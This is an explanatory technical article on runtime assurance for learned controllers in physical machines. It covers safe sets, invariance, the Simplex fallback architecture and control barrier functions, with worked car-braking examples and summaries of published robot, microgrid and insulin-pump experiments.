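# Runtime assurance for learned controllers: what shields, barrier certificates and verified fallback controllers guarantee

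## What is a safety envelope, and why put one around a learned controller?

Runtime assurance is a method for keeping a machine safe while a controller that nobody has fully verified is operating it. A small piece of software between the controller and the machine checks each command before it reaches the motors or brakes. It overrides any command that would cause the machine to break a safety requirement, either immediately or seconds later. The safety envelope is the set of conditions within which this software keeps the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists uses in road vehicles, walking robots, air traffic control, spacecraft and robot arms. The controller can also be a person. On the F-16 fighter, a system called Auto GCAS takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

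Much of the current interest concerns learned controllers, which are programs, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from examples or trial and error instead of rules an engineer wrote. A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of simple units, and training sets the numerical weights that connect them. An engineer who reads those weights learns very little about what the network will do in situations outside its training data.

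### Why not verify the network itself?

Verifying a controller means proving that it meets a stated requirement in every situation the requirement covers. Testing cannot do this because it samples only some of those situations. In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) say that outlier detection, robustness training and other techniques for making networks more reliable have the same limitation: they often reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. If the controller keeps learning in use, tests done beforehand cannot cover its later behaviour. The required failure rates can also be very low. Commercial aviation, as Hobbs and colleagues note, counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours, and no test programme flies for that long.

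Proof is possible in principle because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function, but the computation required can grow quickly with the size of the network. A common kind of unit either passes its signal on or outputs zero, so a network with 100 such units can have up to 2^100 (about 10^30) patterns of active and inactive units, and a naive proof would have to check them all. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only modestly with network size. Verification tools reduce the work by computing bounds that cover many patterns at once, and splitting the problem into smaller cases only where the bounds are too loose. These tools have improved a lot, and the benchmarks in the 2026 round of the field's yearly competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International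 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

That competition mostly concerns whether a network in isolation keeps its output within a given range for a given range of inputs. A controller is harder to analyse because it works in a closed loop. Its output moves the machine, the machine's new state becomes the next input, and any looseness in the bounds at one step carries over into the next. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, who run a separate competition for closed-loop systems, call this problem a key challenge in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026). Their benchmarks are small. In one, the task is to show that a cruise controller with five layers of 20 units keeps a safe distance from the car in front for the five seconds after that car starts to brake.

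The best recent tools handle that example easily. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) certified a discrete-time version of it in half a second, where an older tool took 111 seconds. It also tested a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose controller had three layers of 64 units and had to bring the drone into a narrow band of altitudes within five seconds. None of the six tools compared could certify this. Four gave inconclusive results, and two could not accept the problem. These networks are tiny by current standards, and the requirement covered only five seconds of flight from a small set of starting conditions, rather than indefinite operation. A proof of this kind also holds for only one set of weights, so retraining the controller requires a new proof.

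For systems that use the largest models, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues for verifying small parts whose correctness someone can state precisely and check independently, with a verified safe controller on standby at run time. A foundation model, which is a very large network trained on broad data for many uses, is in the paper's view the wrong thing to verify as a whole, because its outputs are random and the tasks it can be given are open-ended. The safety of a vehicle that contains one also depends mostly on how its outputs interact with perception, planning and physical motion.

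Runtime assurance takes the same approach with any controller. The proof covers the checking mechanism and the physics of the machine, and leaves the network out. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof therefore gets no harder as the controller gets more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the controller changes. They also warn that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system but is no substitute for having some confidence in the controller to begin with.

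### The loop

The *state* of a system is a list of numbers sufficient to predict how it will behave, such as the position and speed of a car. It can also include the surroundings, such as the position of a car in front. A *command* is what the controller can set at each instant, such as an acceleration, within the physical limits of parts like brakes and motors. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the command. Many models add a *disturbance* to account for everything the rule leaves out, such as wind, worn parts or errors in the model.

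The *primary controller* is the high-performance controller that nobody has verified. The *fallback controller* is a simpler one that takes over to keep the system safe, for example by braking to a stop. A *safety filter* is any mechanism that takes the state and a proposed command and returns either the same command or a safer one. These names vary across the literature, where the fallback controller is sometimes called a "backup", "baseline" or "safety" controller.

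In each cycle, sensors measure the system and software estimates its state. The primary controller uses that estimate to propose a command, and the filter works out where the command would lead. If the result is acceptable, the filter passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise, it sends a different one. The machine moves and the cycle repeats, often many times a second. Hobbs and colleagues make safety the filter's first priority and staying as close as possible to the proposed command its second. The filter needs no information about how the primary controller chose that command.

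### The constraint set and the safe set

The *constraint set* contains every state that breaks no safety requirement at this instant. For a car, that would be every state in which it is not touching anything. This set is too broad to define "acceptable", because it includes a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. A filter that waited for the car to leave the set would act too late.

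Hobbs and colleagues work this example out exactly. A car drives straight at a wall. Its position is x1, with the wall at 0, so x1 is negative until the car reaches the wall. Its velocity is x2, which is positive when the car moves towards the wall. The command u is the acceleration, which ranges from -1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration towards the wall). By definition, x1 changes at the rate x2, and x2 changes at the rate u. The constraint set contains every state with x1 ≤ 0.

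Now suppose the car brakes as hard as it can. From speed x2 it needs a time x2 to stop, and it covers a distance of x2²/2 while doing so. The distance available is -x1. The car can stop in time if x2²/2 is no greater than -x1, or, after multiplying by two and rearranging, if

h(x) = -2·x1 - x2² ≥ 0.

This condition applies when x2 is positive. When the car is standing still or backing away, h(x) is -x1, so any position short of the wall is safe. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 make up the *safe set*. They all lie in the constraint set, and from each of them the car can stay in the constraint set forever.

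A car at distance 2 from the wall, moving at speed 1, has state (-2, 1) and h = 4 - 1 = 3. It is safe because full braking would stop it within half a unit of distance, with 1.5 to spare. At the same distance and speed 2, the state is (-2, 2) and h = 4 - 4 = 0, so the car is on the boundary of the safe set. If it brakes fully, it stops exactly at the wall, which the constraint x1 ≤ 0 just permits. If it brakes any less, it crashes. At distance 1 and speed 2, the state is (-1, 2) and h = 2 - 4 = -2. The car is still in the constraint set, but it needs two units of distance to stop and has only one, so no controller can prevent a crash. Even with full braking, it reaches the wall about 0.6 time units later at a speed of about 1.4.

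A filter for this car therefore has to test whether the *next* state will be in the safe set. Suppose it runs every half unit of time and the primary controller always proposes full acceleration. From (-2, 1), half a unit of full acceleration leads to (-1.375, 1.5), where h = 0.5. That is still in the safe set, so the filter allows the command. A second half unit would lead to (-0.5, 2), where h = -3, so the filter has to override the command. The closest command that keeps the car in the safe set is an acceleration of about -0.63, which is fairly hard braking. It leaves the car on the boundary, and from there only full braking will keep it short of the wall. The car stays in the safe set throughout, even though the primary controller proposes full acceleration at every step.

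### Invariance

This example relies on a property called forward invariance. A set of states is *forward invariant* under a given controller if the system, once inside the set, never leaves it. Engineers can check this for all future time by proving that no step leads out of the set, whereas they could not simulate an endless future. If the set also lies within the constraint set, every state in it is safe.

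Whether a set is forward invariant depends on both the system and its controller. The car's safe set is forward invariant under full braking. A fallback controller that uses only half the available braking doubles the stopping distance from x2²/2 to x2², so it can avoid the wall from a smaller set of states. At distance 2 from the wall, the highest safe speed drops from 2 to about 1.4.

A set is *control invariant* if at least one controller that respects the command limits makes it forward invariant. The largest control invariant set inside the constraint set is the *viability kernel*. It is the largest safe set that any controller can achieve. At every state outside it, either the constraint is already violated or no controller can rule out a violation. In the car example, the viability kernel is the set h(x) ≥ 0.

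*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) shows why a filter should use the largest set, the viability kernel. Such a filter can be "least-restrictive", meaning that it overrides only commands that would take the system out of the kernel at the next step. The designer can then train the primary controller for performance alone and leave safety to the filter. In this ideal case, the best performance achievable with the filter equals the best that any safe controller could achieve.

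Real filters usually fall short of this. The two-variable car has a formula for its viability kernel, but most machines do not, and the standard numerical method computes the set on a grid of states. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, points out that the computation this method requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the car needs 10,000 points, while a quadrotor with twelve state variables would need 10^24. So engineers settle for a smaller set that they can prove invariant. For example, *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) uses ellipsoids together with a known control law because the viability kernel is often too difficult to compute exactly.

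A smaller set is just as safe but more conservative, because the filter will block commands that would have done no harm. If the set is too small, the machine can't do its job. Hsu and colleagues observe that in static surroundings, the positions in which a robot stands still without touching anything form a safe set, but a robot confined to them never does any work. They also describe prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap in motorway traffic and took the off-ramp instead. The difficulty is usually not in finding a safe set, but often in finding one large enough to be useful.

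### The form of the guarantee

All the guarantees in this field take roughly the same form. If the system starts in the safe set and the assumptions behind the proof hold, it stays in the safe set for as long as it runs, whatever the primary controller does.

We can show by induction that a system that starts in the safe set stays there. If the state is in the set now, at least one available command keeps the next state in the set, because the set is control invariant. The filter allows only such commands, so the next state is also in the set, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The proof doesn't depend on how the primary controller chooses the commands it proposes, so that controller can be a neural network of any size, a network still in training, or a human operator.

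The guarantee depends on both "if"s. A filter switched on when the car is already at (-1, 2) guarantees nothing. The assumptions matter because the proof is about a model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from the model are invalid when the real machine departs significantly from it. A proof can account for disturbances in two ways. A robust guarantee holds for every disturbance within a stated bound, such as every gust of wind up to a certain speed. A probabilistic guarantee holds with a stated probability, so it leaves a small chance of failure even when every assumption is true. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds a third and weaker kind of support, good results in tests on hardware, and objects to using the unqualified label "safe" for all three.

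Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee specifies the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failure, much as the makers of self-driving cars specify the roads, weather and hours for which they designed the car. They are answering the common objection that such methods promise absolute safety, which no engineer can deliver. Their account seems right, but it also means that the guarantee is only as reliable as the evidence that those conditions hold in use.

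Three kinds of mechanism provide this kind of guarantee, and they differ mainly in how they choose the replacement command. The Simplex architecture switches from the primary controller to a verified fallback controller before the system can leave the safe set. A barrier function filter makes the smallest change to the command that keeps a function of the state, much like h(x) above, from falling below zero. A shield works on systems with discrete states and actions, such as a robot on a grid, and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation according to a model of the surroundings.

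## How does the Simplex architecture use a simple, verified controller as a fallback?

In the Simplex architecture, a decision module checks the machine's state at regular intervals and connects either the primary controller or the fallback to the machine. Simplex predates the current interest in neural networks. Its inventors wanted to replace a factory's control software without stopping the factory.

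### Safe upgrades for running systems

Simplex came from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, explain the need for it with a story from industry. A research department had found a way to improve a plant's yield and shown that it worked on a pilot line. The change needed only small edits to the control program, but the technician who wrote the program had left, and the last attempt to edit it had brought the process down at a cost of thousands of dollars. The line manager persuaded the company not to make the change.

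The usual protection against computer failure was to run the same program on several machines and follow the majority. But identical copies share the same bugs. Sha and colleagues pointed out that voting also creates an "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade a minority of the machines, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues proposed running programs that may give different outputs as long as each meets the same safety requirements. They called this analytic redundancy and compared it to the oxygen masks on an airliner, which work less well than a pressurised cabin but keep the passengers alive. Similarly, an old, trusted program can stand by as a backup while a new one runs.

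Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1996) made the same case in *Evolving dependable real-time systems* for off-the-shelf components, whose vendor upgrades inevitably contain some bugs. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated Simplex on plasma-enhanced chemical vapor deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

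Sha gave the idea its general form in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, which Sha supervised, summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the simple one and gains the features of the complex one. It works when engineers can separate what a system must do from what they would like it to do. A controller that does only what is required can be simple enough to verify, and a neural network can serve as the complex controller.

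### The recovery region

The engineers first choose a fallback control law simple enough to analyse, then prove that it keeps the machine in the constraint set. No fallback can do this from every state, so the proof applies only to a set of states called the *recovery region*. This region lies within the constraint set and is forward invariant under this one controller, so it may be smaller than the viability kernel. For the car and the wall, the recovery region of a fallback that brakes fully is the whole viability kernel, h(x) ≥ 0.

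Engineers classically find the region with a *Lyapunov function*, V, which behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the point where the fallback brings the machine to rest, positive everywhere else, and falls while the fallback is in control. If V starts at or below some level c, it stays there, so the states with V ≤ c form a forward invariant set. For a linear system, V can be a weighted sum of squares and products of the state variables, written xᵀPx, where the matrix P holds the weights. The set is then an ellipse or, with more than two variables, an ellipsoid. Engineers look for the largest ellipsoid that lies within the constraint set and keeps the fallback's commands within their limits.

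Take a gentler fallback for the car, one that parks it one unit from the wall. Let e be the car's position relative to the parking spot, positive towards the wall, and let the command be u = -e - x2. The function

V = 1.5·e² + e·x2 + x2²

then falls at the rate e² + x2². Wherever V ≤ 0.83, the command stays between -1 and 1 and the car does not touch the wall, so this ellipse is a valid recovery region. It is a cautious one. At the parking spot it allows speeds up to 0.91, although full braking could stop the car from 1.41. A car standing still two units from the wall has V = 1.5 and falls outside the ellipse, though it is in no danger at all.

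Testing whether a state lies in an ellipsoid takes a few multiplications, which suits small processors. But ellipsoidal regions are conservative, as the example shows. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that these regions are always symmetric and convex, while the true region may be neither.

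Reachability analysis, which computes every state the system can reach from a given set, allows recovery regions of other shapes. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) follow the fallback from a set of starting states until further steps reach no new states. In their teaching example, a single variable must stay between -3 and 8, and the analysis from starting values between 0 and 1 gives a recovery region of only -1 to 2. Further proofs and repairs to the fallback, made while the system runs, widen the region to between -1 and 8.

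### The switching margin

The decision module acts at fixed intervals. It must therefore switch while the car is still inside the recovery region, with enough margin for anything the primary controller might do before the next check. Let Δ be the length of this interval, the decision period. The worst command is full acceleration towards the wall, u = 1. After one period of it, the car is x2·Δ + Δ²/2 closer to the wall and its speed has risen to x2 + Δ. Putting both changes into h(x) = -2·x1 - x2² shows that

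h falls by 4·x2·Δ + 2·Δ².

At speed 1 with Δ = 0.1, that is 0.42. If h is at least 0.42, the primary controller can keep control, because the fallback could take over at the next check and still stop the car in time. Otherwise, the module must switch. Full braking from speed 1 takes 0.5 units, and the module switches when the wall is less than 0.71 units away. Half of the extra 0.21 covers the distance the car travels before the next check, and the other half covers the increase in stopping distance if the car speeds up to 1.1.

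The margin grows with speed and with the time between checks. At speed 2 it is 0.82. At speed 1, it is 2.5 if the module checks every half unit of time and about 0.04 if it checks every hundredth of a unit. More frequent checks let the primary controller use more of the recovery region.

Suppose the car starts two units from the wall at speed 1, where h = 3, and the primary controller always outputs full acceleration. Over five periods of 0.1, h falls to 2.58, 2.12, 1.62, 1.08 and then 0.5, and the speed rises to 1.5. A sixth period would lower h to -0.12, so the module switches to full braking. h then stays constant, because the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the distance to the wall. The car stops 0.25 units from the wall.

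This rule assumes the worst possible command. Phan, Grosu and colleagues describe it as one of several options in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. The module can instead simulate the command that the primary controller has proposed and check whether the next state is in the recovery region. That allows it to wait longer, because a car that coasts at speed 1 loses only 0.2 from h in a period of 0.1. If disturbances make the next state uncertain, the module can compute all the states the machine might reach within the period and check that they are all in the region.

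### What the proof covers

The fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely from any state in the recovery region, and the decision module always switches to it before the primary controller can take the system out of that region. Together, these properties guarantee that a system that starts in the region stays safe, by the same induction as for any safety filter.

Nobody proves anything about the primary controller, which may propose a dangerous command in every state. If it does, the fallback will be in control nearly all the time, and the system will be safe but probably useless. The proof does not show that the machine will finish its task, or that the primary controller is any better than the fallback.

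Maderbacher and colleagues observe that the original Simplex papers, and many recent ones, assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule, although both are hard to obtain. A system that skips the verification loses all the guarantees Simplex is meant to provide. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes one alternative, which is to check the fallback's plans at run time instead of proving the fallback correct in advance. Even a sound proof of the fallback can stop applying after a physical fault, such as worn brakes.

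### Latched and unlatched switching

In a *latched* design, the fallback keeps control once it has taken over. Phan and colleagues report that early versions of Simplex disabled the primary controller if it issued an unrecoverable command (one that would take the system out of the recovery region), and that it stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. This makes sense for software upgrades, because the failure has revealed a bug and the old program can run the plant while engineers fix it.

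Latching suits learned controllers less well, because a network may fail in one unusual situation and work well everywhere else, and many fallbacks cannot continue the task. For example, a rover whose fallback is to brake would stay stopped. An *unlatched* design therefore returns control to the primary controller when a second condition holds.

The simplest such condition is that the module would no longer need to switch to the fallback, but this can make control switch repeatedly between the two controllers. In the car example, the fallback takes over at speed 1.5 with h = 0.5. After three periods of braking, the speed is 1.2 and the required margin has dropped to 0.5, so the module returns control to the primary controller. The primary controller accelerates for one period and uses up the entire margin. The fallback then has to brake until the car stops, exactly at the wall. The car stays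 safe, but returning control for that one period was no use.

A stricter condition avoids this. If the module hands back control only when h is large enough for three periods of full acceleration, it waits until the car has slowed to 0.2, and the primary controller then keeps control for at least three periods. Phan and colleagues suggest two general rules of this kind. The module can simulate the primary controller for a number of steps and hand back control if no switch would occur, or it can wait until the state is a chosen distance from the switching boundary. Neither rule has to be exact. The module still checks every command after the handover, so a poor choice reduces performance but not safety.

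### Retraining the primary controller after a failure

A network that has just output an unrecoverable command may well do so again when it regains control. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues therefore retrains the network while the fallback is in control. The network continues to output commands, but the machine does not execute them. A simulation predicts where each command would have led, and a learning algorithm heavily penalizes the network for the unrecoverable ones.

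The penalties made a large difference in tests on an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must keep balanced upright. The researchers compared them with an alternative in which the filter replaces each unrecoverable command with a safe one and the network trains on the replacement. After a million training steps, the networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Networks trained with penalties proposed none in 1,000 runs of 500 steps each. This is probably because when a network sees only the safe replacements, its training gives it no evidence that its own proposals were bad.

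They then tested the full architecture on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback brakes to a stop, turns to a safe heading and moves off slowly enough to stop again. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the module switches to the fallback if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres, and it returns control when the nearest one is at least 0.81 metres away. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave about 71,000 retraining updates.

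To measure the effect of retraining, the researchers ran the network without Simplex from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training improved the network less than these 71,000 updates, presumably because the updates came from the situations in which it was failing. The retrained network still needed the fallback because it remained unsafe in some runs.

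Their other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin makes blood glucose fall dangerously low, and the controller cannot remove insulin, so the fallback switches the pump off. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, and it led to an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 evaluation runs, but in none after 61 retraining updates.

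This fallback protects the patient only against low glucose. If the pump stays off, glucose eventually rises too far, so a latched design would replace the danger of low glucose with that of high glucose. The recovery region can only protect against dangers that the safety requirement covers, and here the requirement sets no upper limit on glucose.

### Deriving the switching rule from a barrier certificate

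For the car, the switching margin took a few lines of algebra. For a machine with many interacting variables, it needs a general method. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, start from a barrier certificate, a function h of the state whose sign and rate of change prove that the fallback never lets the system reach an unsafe state. They predict the value of h at the end of the next period with a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates a function from its current value, its rate of change, the rate at which that rate changes, and so on:

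predicted h = h + h′·Δ + h″·Δ²/2 + ...

The sum stops after a fixed number of terms, so the module lowers the prediction by the largest error that the missing terms could cause. It switches to the fallback controller if the result is zero or less, or if the state is so close to the edge of its normal operating range that the error bound might not hold. The demanding calculations are done beforehand, so at run time the module only has to evaluate a polynomial.

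The car's margin is a special case because its expansion has no error to subtract. Under full acceleration, h′ is -4·x2, h″ is -4 and all later terms are zero, so the margin falls by exactly 4·x2·Δ + 2·Δ².

One step in the published proof seems unjustified, because it treats a bound on h at the end of the period as a bound for the whole period. In general, h could drop below zero and recover before the period ends. This cannot happen for the car at full acceleration, because h falls steadily. A general rule would need a bound on the lowest value of h during the period.

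Damare and colleagues tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with its own solar panels, diesel generator and battery. The safety requirement was to keep the voltage from the solar unit within 3% of 480 volts, and the module made a decision every 3.2 milliseconds. The fallback was a droop controller, a standard device in power systems that adjusts voltage in proportion to the load. The primary controller, a neural network with four layers of 128 units, brought the voltage close to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average in the simplest configuration, compared with 102.3 milliseconds for the fallback.

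To test whether the rule switched too early, they substituted a primary controller that only raised the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched after 127.4 steps on average, and without it the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2. This margin of about three steps barely restricts the primary controller.

They also searched for small changes to the network's input that would make it propose an unrecoverable command. From 100,000 starting states, they found 8, 6 and 5 such cases in three configurations of the microgrid. The network alone broke the voltage limit in every case, and Simplex prevented every violation. After retraining, the networks still failed on some of these inputs when the module required a margin of only two steps before returning control. With a margin of three or four steps, the fallback kept control for longer, the network received more training, and it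 no longer failed on any of the inputs.

These results come from a detailed simulator. The proof assumes the microgrid model is exact, and the authors leave noise and other uncertainty to future work.

### A pendulum and a rover with neural networks

Using the Simplex architecture on physical machines takes considerable engineering. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) test it on two machines. They run the neural network under Linux and put the decision module and fallback in a separate partition of the same computer. A hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, keeps a crash or cyber-attack in the network's partition from spreading to the other. On one of the machines, the decision module also checks that the network's commands arrive on time, so the fallback can take over when commands are late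 as well as when they are wrong.

That machine was a rotary inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motor-driven arm. The recovery region is an ellipsoid with xᵀPx = 1 at its edge. The fallback takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1 and returns control to the network once xᵀPx has fallen below 0.1. When the researchers pushed the pole, the network began to lose control of it, and the fallback steadied the pole and later returned control to the network.

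However, the researchers left out the look-ahead. The module tests the present state instead of the predicted next one, so the network could in principle take the pendulum out of the true recovery region between two checks. The researchers acknowledge this risk but judged it acceptable because the processor had little time to spare in each cycle and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region. They never saw a failure of this kind. That is reasonable evidence for a laboratory pendulum, but the proof is incomplete without the look-ahead.

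Their other machine was a four-wheeled rover that drove along a corridor using lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The researchers defined three zones around the rover by experiment, without a formal recovery region. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, and one in the middle zone limits it to 1 metre per second. An obstacle in the inner zone stops the rover. This stop is latched, so the network cannot drive again until a human operator acknowledges it. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered the stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the zones slowed the rover and it finished the course without a collision.

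The researchers made the side zones smaller than a cautious design would require, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They relied instead on the network's normal top speed of 1 metre per second. Safety at the sides therefore depended partly on the primary controller's output, which Simplex is supposed to avoid.

### Systems with several controllers

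A complex machine has more than one controller, and giving each its own independent Simplex wrapper may not be enough. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated rover that must never run out of power. Its mission planner chooses destinations, and its navigator steers. When the battery runs low, the planner's fallback selects the last charging station as the destination. This works only if the rover reaches the station on its remaining charge, which the navigator's primary controller does not guarantee.

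Their solution is to give each component a contract that states what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. The navigator's fallback retraces the rover's path, and its contract guarantees that the return trip takes no more than a known multiple of the energy used on the way out. The planner's switching rule relies on that guarantee, so whenever the planner switches to its fallback, the navigator must switch as well. The contracts also let engineers verify each component separately, instead of analysing all 2^n combinations of primary and fallback controllers in a system with n components.

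The planner's rule has the same structure as the car's margin. The battery must hold enough charge for the rover to run at full power for one more period, retrace that period's travel, turn round, and return to the station. In a simulated run with a full charge of 100, the planner switched at 29.07 and the rover reached the station with 0.07 left. The simulation assumed no errors in steering or position, so a real rover would need a larger allowance.

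Phan and colleagues also note that Simplex cannot enforce a requirement that something eventually happen, such as the rover visiting every target, if there is no deadline. The decision module checks one period ahead for an approaching violation, but such a requirement can never be violated at any particular moment. If a deadline is added, a switching rule can protect the requirement.

A single component can also have several fallbacks. Jäger and colleagues built a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path, and gave it two versions of a standard path-following controller as fallbacks. The slower version can recover from more states, but the faster one usually recovers sooner. The primary controller may act as long as either fallback could recover from the predicted next state. If the slower fallback takes over, the module can switch to the faster one as soon as the robot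 reaches a state from which the faster one can recover.

Before deployment, the researchers divided the possible position and heading errors into small cells and proved which cells each fallback would bring the robot back from without leaving the one-metre band. They did this separately for different ranges of path curvature. At run time, the decision module combines only the results for the curvature ahead, which gives a larger recovery region than requiring the proof to hold for every possible bend. The proofs took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. The decision module took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control period.

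The researchers simulated 4,000 runs using the same equations as the proof, and reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds in each. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. Having both fallbacks available let the primary controller keep control slightly farther from the path, up to 0.44 metres on average, compared with 0.41 metres with only the slower fallback and 0.39 metres with only the faster one.

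The physical robot did much worse at first, straying as far as 11 metres with the one-period look-ahead that had been sufficient in simulation. The proof's equations let the robot change speed and direction instantly, but the real one had wheel slip, delays and limited acceleration. The researchers compensated by predicting further ahead. At ten periods, or half a second, each fallback on its own kept the robot within a metre, but the two combined exceeded that limit in 3 of 43 interventions. The violations occurred when the robot went directly to the faster fallback. Every configuration stayed within the limit only when the look-ahead was raised to 15 periods, with a largest deviation of just under 0.7 metres.

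In the last test, the primary controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver on an urban track. The module looked 12 periods ahead and intervened an average of once per run over three runs, excluding activations at the start and end of the track. The robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres. This result depended on the look-ahead, which Jäger and colleagues chose by trial and error rather than deriving it from the proof. They propose to replace it with a certified value by including wheel slip, delays and acceleration limits in the verified model.

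## How does a barrier function keep a system inside its safe set?

The decision module in a Simplex system passes on the primary controller's command or replaces it with the fallback's. A barrier function filter can also change the command slightly. It changes nothing deep inside the safe set and restricts the command more tightly as the system nears the edge. The designer needs a function of the state, like h(x) for the car, and a rule for how fast that function may fall.

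### Nagumo's condition

The idea goes back to a 1942 paper by Mitio Nagumo on when the solutions of a differential equation stay inside a given set. A system that moves continuously can leave a set only by crossing its boundary. It therefore stays inside if it moves inwards or along the boundary at every boundary point, regardless of how it moves in the interior.

When the set consists of the states with h(x) ≥ 0, the boundary is where h(x) = 0, and Nagumo's condition is that dh/dt ≥ 0 there. For the car and the wall, h(x) = -2·x1 - x2², so

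dh/dt = -2·x2 - 2·x2·u = -2·x2·(1 + u).

If the car is moving towards the wall, this is non-negative only when u ≤ -1. Full braking is therefore the only command allowed at the boundary, which agrees with the stopping-distance calculation.

The theorem assumes that the dynamics and the controller do not jump when the state changes slightly, and that the slope of h is not zero on the boundary (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, 2026). The slope matters because, if it is zero, dh/dt is also zero at the boundary, even when the state is leaving the set. For example, suppose a single variable x falls at a constant rate of 1, and let h(x) = x³. At x = 0, dh/dt = -3x² = 0, so the condition appears to hold, yet x passes through zero and out of the set.

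### Barrier certificates and control barrier functions

In 2004, Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced the *barrier certificate*, a function that proves a system safe under one particular controller. The function must be non-negative at every possible starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and its rate of change under that controller must keep it from falling below zero. For the car under full braking, u = -1 and dh/dt = 0, so h is a barrier certificate for that controller. It is not one for a controller that always accelerates, because dh/dt is then -4·x2 and the car hits the wall. Engineers complete the proof before the machine runs, and it does not change any command.

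A *control barrier function* describes the available commands instead of one controller's behaviour, so a filter built on it works with any primary controller. At every state in the safe set, at least one command within the machine's limits must keep h from falling too fast. Aaron Ames and colleagues developed the version that most filters now use, and applied it to adaptive cruise control in 2014.

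### How fast h may fall

A filter that applied Nagumo's condition literally, doing nothing until h reached zero and then allowing only full braking, would work badly in practice. The boundary is infinitely thin, so if a computer checked h only at intervals, the system would usually cross it between checks. The command would also jump from one extreme to the other. If the brakes were slightly stronger than the model assumed, braking would lift h just above zero, the filter would permit full acceleration again, and the command could switch back and forth many times a second, which engineers call chattering.

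Control barrier functions avoid the jump by extending the condition to the whole safe set:

dh/dt ≥ -α·h,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. When h is large it may fall quickly, and the permitted rate shrinks to zero as h does. At h = 0 the inequality becomes Nagumo's condition. (The general theory allows any suitable increasing function of h in place of α·h.)

A short calculation shows why h can never become negative. The product h·e^(αt) changes at the rate e^(αt)·(dh/dt + α·h), which the condition keeps at or above zero. The product therefore never drops below its starting value, h(0), and so

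h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(-αt).

If h(0) is positive, the lower bound h(0)e^(−αt) approaches zero but never reaches it. With α = 1 and h(0) = 3, h is at least 1.10 after one unit of time and at least 0.149 after three.

Outside the safe set, h is negative, so the same inequality requires h to rise. This brings the system back after a gust or a sensor error has pushed it slightly out, but only if a strong enough command is available. The car at (-1, 2), where h = -2, would have to brake at 1.5, but its limit is 1.

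### The quadratic program

In most machine models the command enters the dynamics linearly, as the acceleration does for the car. The condition on dh/dt is then a linear inequality in u, and the filter can look for the nearest command that satisfies it. At each instant it solves the problem

minimise (u - u_des)² subject to dh/dt ≥ -α·h and the limits on u,

where u_des is the command that the primary controller proposed. This is a *quadratic program*, a minimisation of a squared distance under linear constraints, and standard solvers handle small ones in real time.

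For the car moving towards the wall, the condition -2·x2·(1 + u) ≥ -α·h rearranges to

u ≤ α·h/(2·x2) - 1.

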